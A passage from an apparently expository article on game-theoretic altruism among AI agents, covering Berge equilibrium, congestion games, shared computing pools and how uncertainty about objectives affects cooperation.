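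Something similar happened in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), which trained seven agents in the same kind of orchard. Agents rewarded for the others' gains as well as their own produced the highest total, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent. The group also had lower welfare than agents trained only on their own rewards, when welfare was measured with a form of geometric mean, which falls when returns are unequal. In a river-cleaning game, agents with the same kind of reward again produced the most, 1,530 apples for a group of five, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

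*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) varied how much weight each of two agents gave to its own reward in an orchard game. Selfish agents earned a combined 0.49 per time step, agents that maximised the sum of their rewards earned 0.58, and agents with a mixture of altruism and fairness earned 0.72. The agents in this last group gave their own rewards a weight of only 0.3. More altruism also reduced overharvesting. These results fit the idea that altruism helps when selfish agents take too much, although the comparison of methods used a single random seed.

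In the river-cleaning game, more altruism led the two agents to clean more and share the work more evenly, until the weight on an agent's own reward became very small. Rewards and work were then divided much less evenly. Wei and colleagues found that a stronger preference for fairness made both more equal, with little effect on the total amount of cleaning. For altruism to benefit everyone, an agent therefore seems to need some concern for its own user or for an even division.

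Research on traffic gives more exact conditions, but for a different kind of altruist. In Hill and Brown (2024), *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, altruistic drivers count both their own travel time and the delay they cause others, which makes them collective-payoff agents. If all drivers behave this way, total travel time is as low as possible. If only some do, adding more of them is guaranteed not to make congestion worse under three conditions:

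- The network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side.
- Altruistic and selfish drivers can use all the same routes.
- No part of the network produces Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes journeys slower.

Without such conditions, a mixture of altruistic and selfish agents can be worse than universal selfishness. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that the worst possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or one.

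Even in simpler models, the effect of altruism depends on the structure of the resource. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers players who each choose one resource from the same set, with delays that rise in proportion to use. If a fraction α of them care about total delay and the rest are selfish, the total delay at a pure equilibrium is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) times the lowest possible. This bound falls from 4/3 when everyone is selfish to 1 when everyone is altruistic. In congestion games where players may need several resources at once, the worst-case ratio instead rises with altruism. Players who all want the lowest total delay can still be stuck at a poor outcome that none of them can improve alone.

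Courtois and colleagues propose that players in two-player games follow whichever rule, Nash or Berge, leads to the better outcome. Applied to the pool, this would mean that agents act altruistically when the permitted requests are 2 and 3, and in their own interest when they are allowed to request nothing. Haller objects that the proposal gives players no reason to trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who announces that it will follow the altruistic rule still gains by defecting, whatever the other player does or believes.

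## Whether altruistic play holds up over time and among selfish agents

Haller's defector is a self-interested player. A committed altruist in the same position has no use for the extra payoff, so it would not defect. "Stable" can therefore mean several things, and three of them matter here:

- No altruist wants to change its action, given what the others are doing.
- Agents that keep making altruistic best responses eventually stop moving.
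- Altruists survive when selfish agents join the group, or when agents copy whoever earns most.

Every Berge equilibrium meets the first condition, because no agent in it can help another by changing only its own strategy. But altruistic agents may never reach such an equilibrium, and if they do, they may do badly once a selfish agent joins them.

Even the first condition depends on what an altruist tries to raise. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) considers players who adopt each other's aims rather than each other's payoffs. If A adopts B's aim, and B's aim is already to raise A's payoff, then A pursues its own payoff. B does the same, which returns both to the original selfish game. The paper concludes that pure altruism is logically inconsistent. Equal concern for both payoffs avoids this problem, because a player who adopts the aim of someone seeking the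 highest total also seeks the highest total. Altruistic AI agents can avoid it too if each serves the other's user rather than the other agent's goal.

### Two agents that both give way

Suppose two agents need to exchange data and can do so only at the same site. Agent 1 prefers site X and agent 2 prefers site Y.

| | Agent 2 at X | Agent 2 at Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 at X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
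| **Agent 1 at Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either site is a Berge equilibrium. The following account of how agents get there is derived from the definition of an altruistic best response, not taken from a published source. Suppose each agent starts at its own favourite site. Each can help the other only by going to where the other is. If they move at the same time, they swap places and remain apart, and they keep swapping indefinitely with a payoff of 0. If agent 1 moves first, both are at Y, agent 2's favourite site, and they stay there because agent 2 cannot help by moving. The agent that moves first ends up at the site it likes less.

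The agents swap because they respond at the same time, each to a position the other is about to leave. Altruism is not the cause, since two selfish agents would also swap if each gained only by joining the other, as they do here.

Taking turns solves this, and so does some randomness in the timing. If each agent moves with probability 1/2 in every round, exactly one of them moves half the time, and they meet after two rounds on average. Messages help only if they break the symmetry. Two altruists that both announce "I will come to you" at the same moment are no better off than if they had sent no messages. They would do better if one spoke first, if they had agreed in advance that the agent with the lower ID number stays put, or if they both watched the same coin toss. The coin toss gives each of them an average payoff of 1.5, so neither always gets its second choice.

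In the pool of computing time, whether anyone uses the resource can depend on whether the agents respond simultaneously or in turn. If three altruists each start by requesting 2 units and respond simultaneously, all of them cut their requests to 0 and reach the idle-pool equilibrium. If they respond in turn, the first two cut their requests to 0. The third then affects nobody, so it can keep its 2 units, and its user earns 20.

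The order of moves matters even more when agents have a secondary instruction to serve their own user if nobody else is affected. If they take turns, the last one ends up requesting 6 units and earning 36. If they respond simultaneously, they all first cut their requests to 0, then see that the pool is unused and request 6 each. The total of 18 overloads the pool and each user loses 36. The agents then all drop to 0 again.

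Collective-payoff agents overcorrect in a similar way. If each requests 3 units, the total is 3 units too high, and each agent cuts its own request by the full 3. They then all see an empty pool and request 6. If each agent instead makes only a third of the correction it thinks necessary, all three move immediately to 2 units each, which is efficient and equal. Any fraction below two thirds also eventually leads them to this split.

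Turn-taking doesn't help if the game has no pure equilibrium. When one agent wants to share a server and the other wants to avoid sharing, two altruists keep switching to satisfy each other. Powers and colleagues studied a more gradual adjustment, in which a population slowly shifts towards actions that currently do better. In two-player coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas with two actions, the population settled on pure equilibria. In matching pennies, which has the same structure as the server example, it could cycle indefinitely. They found that the cycling stops if one player puts a negative weight on its own payoff. Because one player's loss is the other's gain in this game, that player is in effect an altruist facing a selfish opponent. Both players then want the same outcome, unlike two altruists or two selfish players.

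### Acting altruistically out of self-interest

Courtois and colleagues try to explain how altruistic behaviour could survive among players who care only about their own results. They suppose that players choose a general disposition before they meet anyone. Their main example has the same structure as Sugden's Trust Game. With the numbers they use, the only difference in payoffs is that a player who exploits the other's trust gets 4 instead of 5.

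A player with the Berge disposition trusts and honours when it believes its partner is also a Berge player, and otherwise behaves selfishly. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, Berge players each get a payoff of 2 when they play each other and lose nothing to selfish players, who always get 0. A self-interested player would then choose the Berge disposition.

Recognition may fail, however. Let p be the chance that two Berge players recognise each other, and q the chance that a Berge player mistakes a selfish player for one of its own. Courtois and colleagues calculate that if half the population has the Berge disposition, it pays when p is more than 1.25 times q. Their formula gives a much higher threshold when Berge players are rare. With these payoffs and a share φ of Berge players, the condition is

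p/q > 3/4 + 1/(4φ).

At a share of 10%, p must be 3.25 times q, and at 1% almost 26 times. The disposition can therefore persist once it is common, but a few Berge players in a selfish population need to be very good at telling each other from selfish players, who have good reason to imitate them.

Haller's objection applies when players have only an announcement to go on. As Haller reports, *How to Play Games?* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2015), the published version of the proposal, responds with conditional cooperation, in which each player believes the other will cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects. Many people seem to behave this way. In public-goods experiments cited in the 2011 version, between 50% and 65% of subjects contributed on condition that others did, and fewer than 30% took advantage of others' contributions.

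The belief gives a player a reason to cooperate only if its partner can see its move before choosing. In a single simultaneous game, the partner cannot see the move and so cannot respond to it. Haller allows that both players would cooperate if each wrongly believed that it was moving first, but their mistaken beliefs would need an explanation.

Repetition can remove the difficulty because agents can respond to each other's earlier moves. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects in every later round. A selfish partner can get 3 in every round, or 5 once and 1 in each round after that. Cooperating is at least as good for the partner if the chance of another round is always at least 1/2. In the pool, three selfish agents can keep to 2 units each if they all go back to taking 3 once anyone cheats. Cheating gives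 an agent 16 once instead of 12, then 9 in each later round, so restraint is at least as good if the chance of another round is always at least 4/7.

These agreements depend on the threat of punishing defectors. An unconditional altruist would not carry out that threat, because punishment lowers the defector's payoff. Two altruists don't need the threat to cooperate, but a selfish agent does, so it has a reason to cooperate with a conditional cooperator but not with an altruist.

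### When only one side cares

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of agents playing 100 rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gave weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own, so λ is 0 for a selfish agent, 1/2 for a collective-payoff agent and 1 for the altruist of Berge equilibrium.

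When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in about half the rounds at λ = 0.4 and in more than 80% at 0.5. Pairs at 0.7 recovered quickly from occasional defections, whereas pairs with little concern for each other typically stayed at mutual defection. But when an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner kept defecting, so the selfish agent got 5 per round and the other got nothing.

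The payoffs explain why the more caring agent doesn't stop cooperating. According to Albarracin and colleagues, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p tends to cooperate if λ exceeds (p + 1)/5, leaving aside habit and reciprocity. The threshold is 0.4 if the partner is sure to cooperate and 0.2 if it is sure to defect. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own by 2 and raises the cooperator's by 3. The agent therefore needs less concern for its partner to keep cooperating when the partner is exploiting it.

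Better prediction does not fix this. Some of the agents inferred their partner's character from its past moves, but λ was fixed, so an agent could recognise exploitation and still have no reason to withdraw. Accurate prediction also did not make selfish agents cooperate. Planning several rounds ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that played tit-for-tat, a strategy of copying the other player's previous move. That fits the case for conditional cooperation, since an agent that looks ahead can foresee the payoff it will lose later by defecting.

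### Copying whoever earns most

The pool shows how altruists fare among selfish agents. The payoffs below again come from the game itself, and agents may request any amount, including nothing.

| Altruists among the three agents | Payoff to each altruist's user | Payoff to each selfish agent's user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 3, all deferring | 0 | – | 0 |

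One or two altruists raise the total, but their own users get nothing.

Collective-payoff agents do no better among selfish agents. Two selfish agents that have the pool to themselves request 4 units each. Their total of 8 is already above the efficient 6, so a collective-payoff agent that joins them also requests nothing, even though it gives weight to its own user. A Kantian agent that keeps to its 2 units loses less. Its two selfish neighbours increase their requests to 3.33 each, which leaves it with a payoff of 6.67, compared with 9 if it had been selfish.

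If users replace their agents with copies of whichever earned the most, selfish agents take over in all these cases. Courtois and colleagues suggest that evolution may nevertheless have favoured mutual support, citing Peter Kropotkin's argument in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that cooperation helps groups survive in harsh conditions. In the pool with requests of 2 and 3, a group in which everyone requests 2 outperforms a group in which everyone requests 3, but within a mixed group, an agent that requests 3 always earns 50% more than one that requests 2. Whether the group benefit outweighs the individual advantage depends on how often agents interact with others of their own type.

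Biologists and economists call it assortative matching when similar individuals meet more often than chance would bring them together. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. If a share φ of the population cooperates, a direct calculation shows that cooperators earn more than defectors when

2r > (1 − r)(1 + φ).

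A few cooperators can spread among defectors if r is above 1/3, and a few defectors cannot spread among cooperators if r is above 1/2. When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, a third of the population cooperates.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would survive in general if people act rationally on them, those who do well materially become more common, and nobody can observe anyone else's preferences. The preference they found to be stable mixes self-interest with the aim of a Kantian agent. The weight κ on the Kantian aim depends on how assortative the matching is, and in the simplest case κ equals r. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with these preferences that expects its partner to cooperate with probability φ prefers to cooperate when 2κ > (1 − κ)(1 + φ). This is the earlier inequality with κ in place of r,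 so when the two are equal, the agent prefers the action that gives it the higher expected material payoff under that degree of assortative matching.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main theorem and a way to repair it. The result also fails if players can randomise or settle on outcomes in which they act differently from one another. If they can randomise, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, so the case for Kantian over altruistic preferences is weaker than the original result suggests.

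Neither result shows that the altruists described by Berge equilibrium would survive. Assortative matching protects only types that do well among themselves. Altruists that shared pools only with each other could still leave the pools idle, and would then earn less than selfish agents that shared only with each other. Agents that run on the same model and share resources mainly with each other are highly assortatively matched, but this helps them only if their way of cooperating works.

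### Mixed populations on shared roads and servers

The altruists in research on congestion games minimise total delay, so they are collective-payoff agents. Brown found that they can do the most harm when they make up half the traffic. The invented example below illustrates this with the three parallel routes that Brown uses for the worst case.

A hundred users each send one job to a server. Fifty of them can choose between a shared server and a slow one that always takes 38 seconds. The other fifty can choose between the same shared server and a private one that always takes 20 seconds. Each job on the shared server takes 0.4 seconds multiplied by the number of jobs sent there. If everyone is selfish, the first fifty use the shared server, the others use the private one, and every job takes 20 seconds.

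Suppose the first fifty users become altruists. A job on the shared server takes 20 seconds and adds about 20 seconds to the other users' combined wait, for a total of 40. A job on the slow server takes only 38 seconds, so the altruists move there. As they leave, the shared server becomes slightly faster than the selfish users' private one, so selfish users take their place. The altruists now wait 38 seconds and the selfish users still wait 20, so nobody gains and the average wait rises from 20 to 29 seconds.

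Brown proves that, on the networks he studies, when delay grows linearly with use, altruism can raise total delay by at most the population share of altruists or of selfish agents, whichever is smaller. If 10% of agents are altruists, total delay can be up to 10% higher than if everyone were selfish, and with an even split it can be up to 50% higher. If delay grows with the square or cube of use, the maximum increase doubles or triples. By comparison, when delays are linear, a fully selfish population's total delay is never more than a third above the lowest possible total.

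The example violates one of Hill and Brown's conditions for safe altruism, which is that everyone can use the same routes. If all hundred users could choose any of the three servers, the altruists would move to the one that takes 20 seconds. The average would stay at 20 seconds as long as at least fifty selfish users remained to fill the shared server, so the altruists would neither help nor harm. With only thirty selfish users, the average would fall to 17.6 seconds, close to the minimum of 17.5.

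The bound in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that improves with the share of altruists also assumes equal access. In more general congestion games where all players put the same weight on the total, raising that weight from 0 to 1 raises the bound on the worst equilibrium from 2.5 to 3 times the minimum total. It also lowers the bound on the best equilibrium from 2 times the minimum to the minimum itself. Players who care about the total are less likely to abandon a good arrangement for private gain, but they are also less likely to abandon a bad one if moving alone would hurt others.

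These limits on the harm don't apply to altruists in the Berge sense, who ignore their own delay. Such a user would leave the shared server for the slow one even if its job took an hour there, because it would delay nobody else.

### Help that depends on the partner

Fixed concern for others invites exploitation, so developers might instead build agents whose generosity depends on how others treat them. An early example is LASE, which Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. A LASE agent gives part of its reward to other agents as gifts. It maximises the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives, so it is a self-interested agent with a rule for sharing rather than an altruist.

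In LASE, the size of a gift depends on how much the recipient's latest action helped the giver, compared with what the giver expected. Suppose there are two agents, and the partner's action is worth 10 to the giver if it helps and 4 if it refuses. If the giver thought both equally likely, it expected 7. When the partner helps, the giver is 3 better off than expected. The two values differ by 6, so the giver gives away 3/6, or half, of its reward. If the partner refuses, the formula gives a negative number and LASE sets the gift to zero. With more agents, the giver divides each share by the number of other agents.

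As a result, agents receive less for reliable help. An agent that was 90% sure its partner would help gives only a tenth of its reward, and one that was certain gives nothing. The agents' predictions are imperfect, and gifts continued throughout the experiments, but agents with much better predictions might stop rewarding their most dependable partners.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. But the temptation to defect was mild, since defecting against a cooperator earned a reward of 1.2 instead of 1. In a four-agent version of the river-cleaning game, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and harvested nothing, but the other three gave it enough of their rewards to bring the Gini coefficient down to about 0.2. Agents trained on the group's total reward harvested more, but their Gini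 coefficient was about 0.5 and two of the four received nothing.

Kong and colleagues also tested LASE among less cooperative agents. When placed with three scripted agents, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only harvested. They also placed a single LASE agent among three selfish learners. A group of four selfish learners earned almost nothing because nobody cleaned. With the LASE agent present, one of the others learned to clean because of its gifts, and the rest could then harvest. An agent trained to maximise the group's reward raised the total by a similar amount, but it cleaned the river itself and received no reward.

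The contrast is encouraging, though it comes from simulations by LASE's designers with at most eight agents. The method also needs partners that learn from gifts. LASE can stop giving to an agent that exploits it, but if that agent's behaviour is fixed, withholding gifts will not make it clean the river. Many users who share a service also cannot transfer part of their benefit to each other. A newer design by Mohamed and colleagues works without transfers. Each agent keeps a record of how well everyone has done in past episodes and gives less weight to its own gains when it has been ahead. In a game where some agents must accept a loss to pull a lever that lets others leave a room, the agents shared the task instead of leaving it to the same ones every time.

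## When agents do not know each other's objectives

An agent that pulls a lever to let others out of a room can safely assume that they want to leave. On a shared computing service, it is harder to know what would help. An agent that wants to give way to a more urgent job has to know which jobs are urgent, and often only the agent running a job knows how urgent it is.

A selfish agent needs to know its own objective, while an altruist needs to know everyone else's, which in a group of ten means nine objectives. A selfish agent must also predict what the others will do, but it can often do so without knowing what they want. In the pool of computing time, its best request depends only on the total that the others request, which it can estimate from how slowly its jobs run. An altruist cannot tell from slow jobs whose work matters most. A collective-payoff agent needs to know every agent's objective,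 including its own.

An altruist can ignore any part of another agent's payoff that its own actions don't affect. In the cleaning game, each hour an agent works lowers its user's payoff by 3. An altruist doesn't need to know the size of this reduction for the other user, because its own cleaning doesn't change the other agent's hours. It only needs to know that a cleaner dataset is worth more to that user.

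### Berge equilibrium with types and beliefs

In game theory, a player's type is whatever it knows and the others don't, which here is usually what its user needs. John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games with this kind of private knowledge in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players*. He imagined a lottery that draws everyone's type before play begins. Each player learns only part of the result, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities. This produces an ordinary game in which a strategy specifies an action for each type the player might have. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium every type of every player plays a best reply to the others' strategies, given its beliefs about their types.

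There seems to be no published Bayesian version of Berge equilibrium. The definition below is an extension that combines Harsanyi's types with the usual Berge condition. Write t for the list of all players' types and s(t) for the actions that the players' strategies prescribe for those types. The strategies s* form a Bayesian Berge equilibrium if

E[uᵢ(s*(t), t)] ≥ E[uᵢ(sᵢ*(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t)]

for every player i and every combination of strategies s₋ᵢ that the others could adopt. E stands for the average over all possible types, weighted by their probabilities. Player i's strategy stays fixed while the others change theirs, together if they like, but each of them can act only on its own type.

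With two players, the condition requires each type of the helper to choose the action that maximizes the recipient's expected payoff under the helper's beliefs. The recipient's beliefs do not matter, so the outcome can still be an equilibrium when the recipient knows that the help is useless.

A finite two-player game with types always has a Bayesian Berge equilibrium if the players may randomise. Swapping the players' payoffs, as before, produces a dual that is also a finite Bayesian game. *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024) notes that Harsanyi proved every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium, and an equilibrium of the dual is a Bayesian Berge equilibrium of the original game. The swap also shows why altruists face a difficulty. A player may know its own payoffs exactly in the original game, but its payoffs in the dual depend on a type that it cannot see.

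The argument assumes that both players agree on the lottery's probabilities, which agents from different developers may not. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that ordinary Bayesian equilibria exist under broad conditions even without this agreement. It applies this result to Cournot competition, the model behind the two radios. If each helper uses its own beliefs, the result carries over to two-player Berge equilibria whenever the dual meets those conditions. But if two altruists are each certain but wrong about what the other needs, they can exchange worthless help indefinitely while remaining in equilibrium.

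With three or more players, there may be no equilibrium, since the earlier games without one are special cases in which each player has a single type. The definition above also allows an equilibrium in which agent 1 knows where agent 3's file is, but agent 2, the only one who can fetch it, makes its best guess at the location. A stricter definition would rule this out by letting the helpers pool what they know before changing their strategies. The stricter version is a better standard for agents that can send each other messages.

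### Serving a user whose needs are unclear

Suppose two agents each have time for one task. Each agent can serve its own user, which is worth 8 to that user, or the other agent's user. Helping the other user is worth 10 if the agent correctly guesses what that user needs and 0 if it doesn't. Each guess is correct with probability q. The table shows expected payoffs, which add up if both agents serve the same user.

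| | B serves A's user | B serves its own user |
|---|---|---|
| **A serves B's user** | 10q, 10q | 0, 8 + 10q |
| **A serves its own user** | 8 + 10q, 0 | 8, 8 |

Whatever A does, B adds 10q to A's payoff by serving A's user and nothing by serving its own. If q is above zero, an altruistic agent therefore serves the other agent's user, and the only Berge equilibrium is for both agents to do so. Each user then gets 10q. If q is below 0.8, this is less than the 8 each user would get if both agents served their own users.

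A collective-payoff agent compares the 10q that the other user gains with the 8 that its own user gives up. It serves the other user only if q is above 0.8.

| Chance of a correct guess | Two altruists | Two collective-payoff agents | Two selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| 0.5 | 5 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| 0.8 | 8 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| 0.9 | 9 each | 9 each | 8 each |

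When agents do not know each other's objectives, mutual service is still a Berge equilibrium, but it may no longer benefit the users. If q, the probability that an agent correctly guesses what the other user needs, is above 0.8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and altruism helps both users. Below 0.8, it is the dual of a prisoner's dilemma and altruism hurts both. Vaisman's condition gives the same threshold. Each agent can guarantee its user 8, so mutual service is a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium only if q is at least 0.8. This is hard to reach by guessing. Even if a user has only two possible needs, an agent with no other information guesses right only half the time.

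The altruist keeps helping at low values of q because a wrong guess does the other user no harm. If a wrong guess did harm worth 10, the expected value of help would be 20q − 10. An altruist would then help only when q is above 0.5, and mutual service would beat self-service only when q is above 0.9. Between 0.5 and 0.9, two altruists would still leave both users worse off than if each agent had served its own user.

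Collective-payoff agents need to know how accurate their guesses are. If they believe that q is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, they serve each other and their users get 6 instead of 8. Overconfidence doesn't change what an altruist does, because it would have served the other user anyway.

The agents may also differ in how well they guess. Suppose A is right with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5. Two altruists serve each other's users, so A's user gets 5 and B's user gets 9. If both agents instead want the highest total, only A serves the other's user. B's user then gets 17, which is more than the total of 14 from mutual service or 16 from self-service, but the user of the agent that guesses better gets nothing.

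Agents could remedy this by telling each other what their users need, but a pure altruist has no reason to do so. If A describes its user's need to B, only A's user gains, and A gives that gain no weight. A would prefer to stay silent if reading the message took even a little time away from B's user. A collective-payoff agent would share the information, and so would a selfish agent with an altruistic partner. Developers could fix this with a secondary instruction to serve one's own user when nobody else is affected, provided that reading messages takes nothing away from the recipient's user.

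### Planning for the worst case

Zhukovskiy and others have studied Berge equilibrium under another kind of uncertainty. In the games that Larbani and Zhukovskii review, every payoff depends on an unknown quantity y. The players know the range of y but have no probabilities for it. No player knows more about y than the others, unlike in a game with types, where each agent knows something that the others don't. In one application, two firms must choose their output without knowing how much a third firm will import.

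Salukvadze and Zhukovskiy (2020), in *The Berge equilibrium*, give a chapter to such games and a section to the "strongly guaranteed" Berge equilibrium. Larbani and Zhukovskii describe its construction in three steps:

1. For each outcome, replace each player's payoff with the lowest value it could take for any y in the range. The worst y may differ from player to player.
2. Find the Berge equilibria of the game with these guaranteed payoffs.
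3. Discard any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one.

An alternative, the "balanced" equilibrium, uses one value of y for all players. The outcome must be a Berge equilibrium at that value, and no other value may lower every player's payoff. Among the pairs of outcome and y that meet both conditions, the players again discard any pair that gives everyone a lower payoff than another pair does.

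The service example shows how cautious the strongly guaranteed version is. Any particular guess might be wrong, so the guaranteed value of help is 0. Helping and not helping are then equally good for an altruist, and all four outcomes in the first table pass the Berge test. The last step rules out mutual service, because mutual self-service guarantees both users 8. This caution is sensible if the agents know nothing about each other's users, but if they guess correctly 99% of the time, each user gets almost 2 less than mutual service would give on average.

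Larbani and Zhukovskii also state a theorem that, under mild conditions, a strongly guaranteed equilibrium exists in mixed strategies for any number of players. The theorem is false for three players. A counterexample is the game in which three agents each give away one unit and y² is added to every payoff, where y lies between −1 and 1. This game meets the theorem's conditions, but the worst case is always y = 0, which leaves the game without the added term, and that game has no Berge equilibrium even in mixed strategies.

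Agents sometimes need to consider neither probabilities nor worst cases. *Bayesian Games*, a set of notes from Brown University, describes an ex-post equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response whatever the others' types are. A similar test for altruists would be whether the same action helps most whatever the other user wants. Guessing what the user needs fails this test, but restraint in the pool passes it when agents can request only 2 or 3. Suppose agent i's payoff is vᵢx(12 − X), where only agent i knows the positive number vᵢ. Smaller requests by the others raise this payoff for every vᵢ, so all three requesting 2 remains a Berge equilibrium. Altruists need to know much less to leave something for others than to provide a particular service.

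### How much error an equilibrium can tolerate

In practice, agents work from estimates. Suppose that for every player and outcome, the estimated payoff ûᵢ is within e of the true payoff uᵢ. The following margin comes directly from the definition of a Berge equilibrium. The relevant alternatives are the outcomes in which player i keeps its action and some of the others change theirs. Let s′ be any one of these. If the estimated payoff at s* beats the estimated payoff at s′ by more than 2e, then

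uᵢ(s*) ≥ ûᵢ(s*) − e > ûᵢ(s′) + e ≥ uᵢ(s′).

If this holds for every player and every relevant alternative, s* is also a Berge equilibrium of the true game. The factor of 2 appears because the estimate may be too high at s* and too low at s′. When the margin is smaller, s* may not be an exact Berge equilibrium of the true game, but it is still an ε-Berge equilibrium with ε = 2e.

In the pool with requests of 2 and 3, the Berge equilibrium is more robust to errors than the Nash equilibrium. Each agent gets 12 at the Berge equilibrium and would get at most 10 if any of the others changed its request. The margin is 2, so the equilibrium survives any errors smaller than 1. At the Nash equilibrium, an agent gets 9 from requesting 3 and would get 8 from requesting 2. That margin is only 1, so the equilibrium is certain to survive only if errors are smaller than 0.5.

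The margin is sufficient but not necessary, because some errors cancel. If an agent overestimates another user's payoff by 5 at every outcome, its choice does not change. Errors that depend only on the recipient's own action also cancel, because the agent compares outcomes in which that action is the same. An altruist in the cleaning game could therefore misjudge the other user's cost of effort by any amount and still make the same choice.

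An equilibrium can also survive much larger errors than its advantage over selfish play can. In the service example with q at 0.9, mutual service gives each user 9, compared with 0 if the other agent stops helping, so the equilibrium survives errors of up to 4.5 in each figure. But mutual service beats self-service by only 1, so errors of just over 0.5 in both figures can reverse that comparison. Agents could therefore be giving each other the best possible help while mistakenly believing that it serves their users better than self-service would.

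Agents in large groups have to get many more payoff comparisons right. With ten agents and two actions each, the Berge condition compares each agent's payoff with 511 alternatives. Unilateral support requires only nine comparisons per agent, one for each of the others. If agents estimate payoffs from experience, they may have seen few of the joint changes that the Berge condition covers.

### Not knowing who is an altruist

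An agent's type can also describe how much it cares about others. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1988), in *Private incentives in social dilemmas*, studied all-or-nothing public goods, such as a project that goes ahead only if enough people contribute. People in their model have altruistic preferences that others do not know precisely. Palfrey and Rosenthal solved the model as a Bayesian game and found support for it in existing experiments where each subject either contributed or did not. If selfish players would never contribute on purpose, they can err only by contributing, so their random mistakes look like altruism in such data.

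An invented example shows why doubts about others' motives matter. Three agents share a service that has broken down, and at least two must work on it to restore it. Restoring it adds 4 to each user's payoff, but each agent that works on it lowers its own user's payoff by 4.5. A selfish agent never works on it. Suppose altruists do, and each of the other two agents is independently an altruist with probability p. An agent's work then determines whether the service is restored only if exactly one of the other two works on it, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

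| Chance that each other agent is an altruist | Chance that a contribution is decisive | Expected gain to all three users | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.16 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.16 | 4.5 |

If the altruists are collective-payoff agents, they all contribute only when p is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range, a contribution will probably achieve nothing because too few others care. Above it, the others will probably do the work anyway. At p = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which each altruist contributes five times out of six. At every p, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, since one agent cannot restore the service alone.

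A pure altruist ignores its own user's cost of 4.5. If it expects other altruists to contribute, it contributes at every p strictly between 0 and 1, even at 0.1 and 0.9, where the expected gain is less than half the cost. As in the service example, uncertainty affects whether contributing is worthwhile but does not change what pure altruists do.

Many agents will fall between selfishness and full concern for the total payoff. Suppose an agent gives its own payoff weight 1 and the other users' payoffs weight a. When each of the others contributes with probability 1/2, this agent contributes if (4 + 8a)/2 is at least 4.5, which means a is at least 0.625. An agent with a lower a behaves like a selfish one in this game, so we can learn little from one observation about how much an agent cares about the others.

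When agents meet repeatedly, uncertainty about each other's motives can encourage them to cooperate. *Cooperation without Reputation* describes a 1982 explanation by David Kreps and colleagues for cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. Players are unsure of their rival's true payoffs, and even a small chance, in their view, that the rival will cooperate can have a large effect. Suppose the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is played for two rounds. A selfish player thinks its partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and is otherwise selfish, and that both kinds of partner cooperate in the first round. Defecting in both rounds earns the player 5 and then 1. Cooperating first and then defecting earns 3, then 5 from a tit-for-tat partner or 1 from a selfish one, which is at least as good if p is at least 1/2. This works only if the player thinks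 its partner might retaliate, because a selfish player has no reason to cooperate with an unconditional altruist.

Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013), in *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, found a similar effect when one player's concern for fairness is known only to that player. In the only kind of equilibrium possible in their model, a player who does not care about fairness cooperates at first to pass for one who does. Early cooperation is therefore weak evidence of good motives. A developer who tests an agent for a few rounds and sees it share might be watching an altruist or a selfish agent that expects more rounds.

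### Inferring objectives from behaviour

An observer who sees an agent leave apples for its partner cannot tell whether the agent cares about the partner or just dislikes apples. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) shows how to distinguish the two explanations by watching the agent in different groups. If the agent also leaves the apples when its partner has no use for them, dislike of apples is the better explanation.

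In their model, agent i maximises

rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' rewards),

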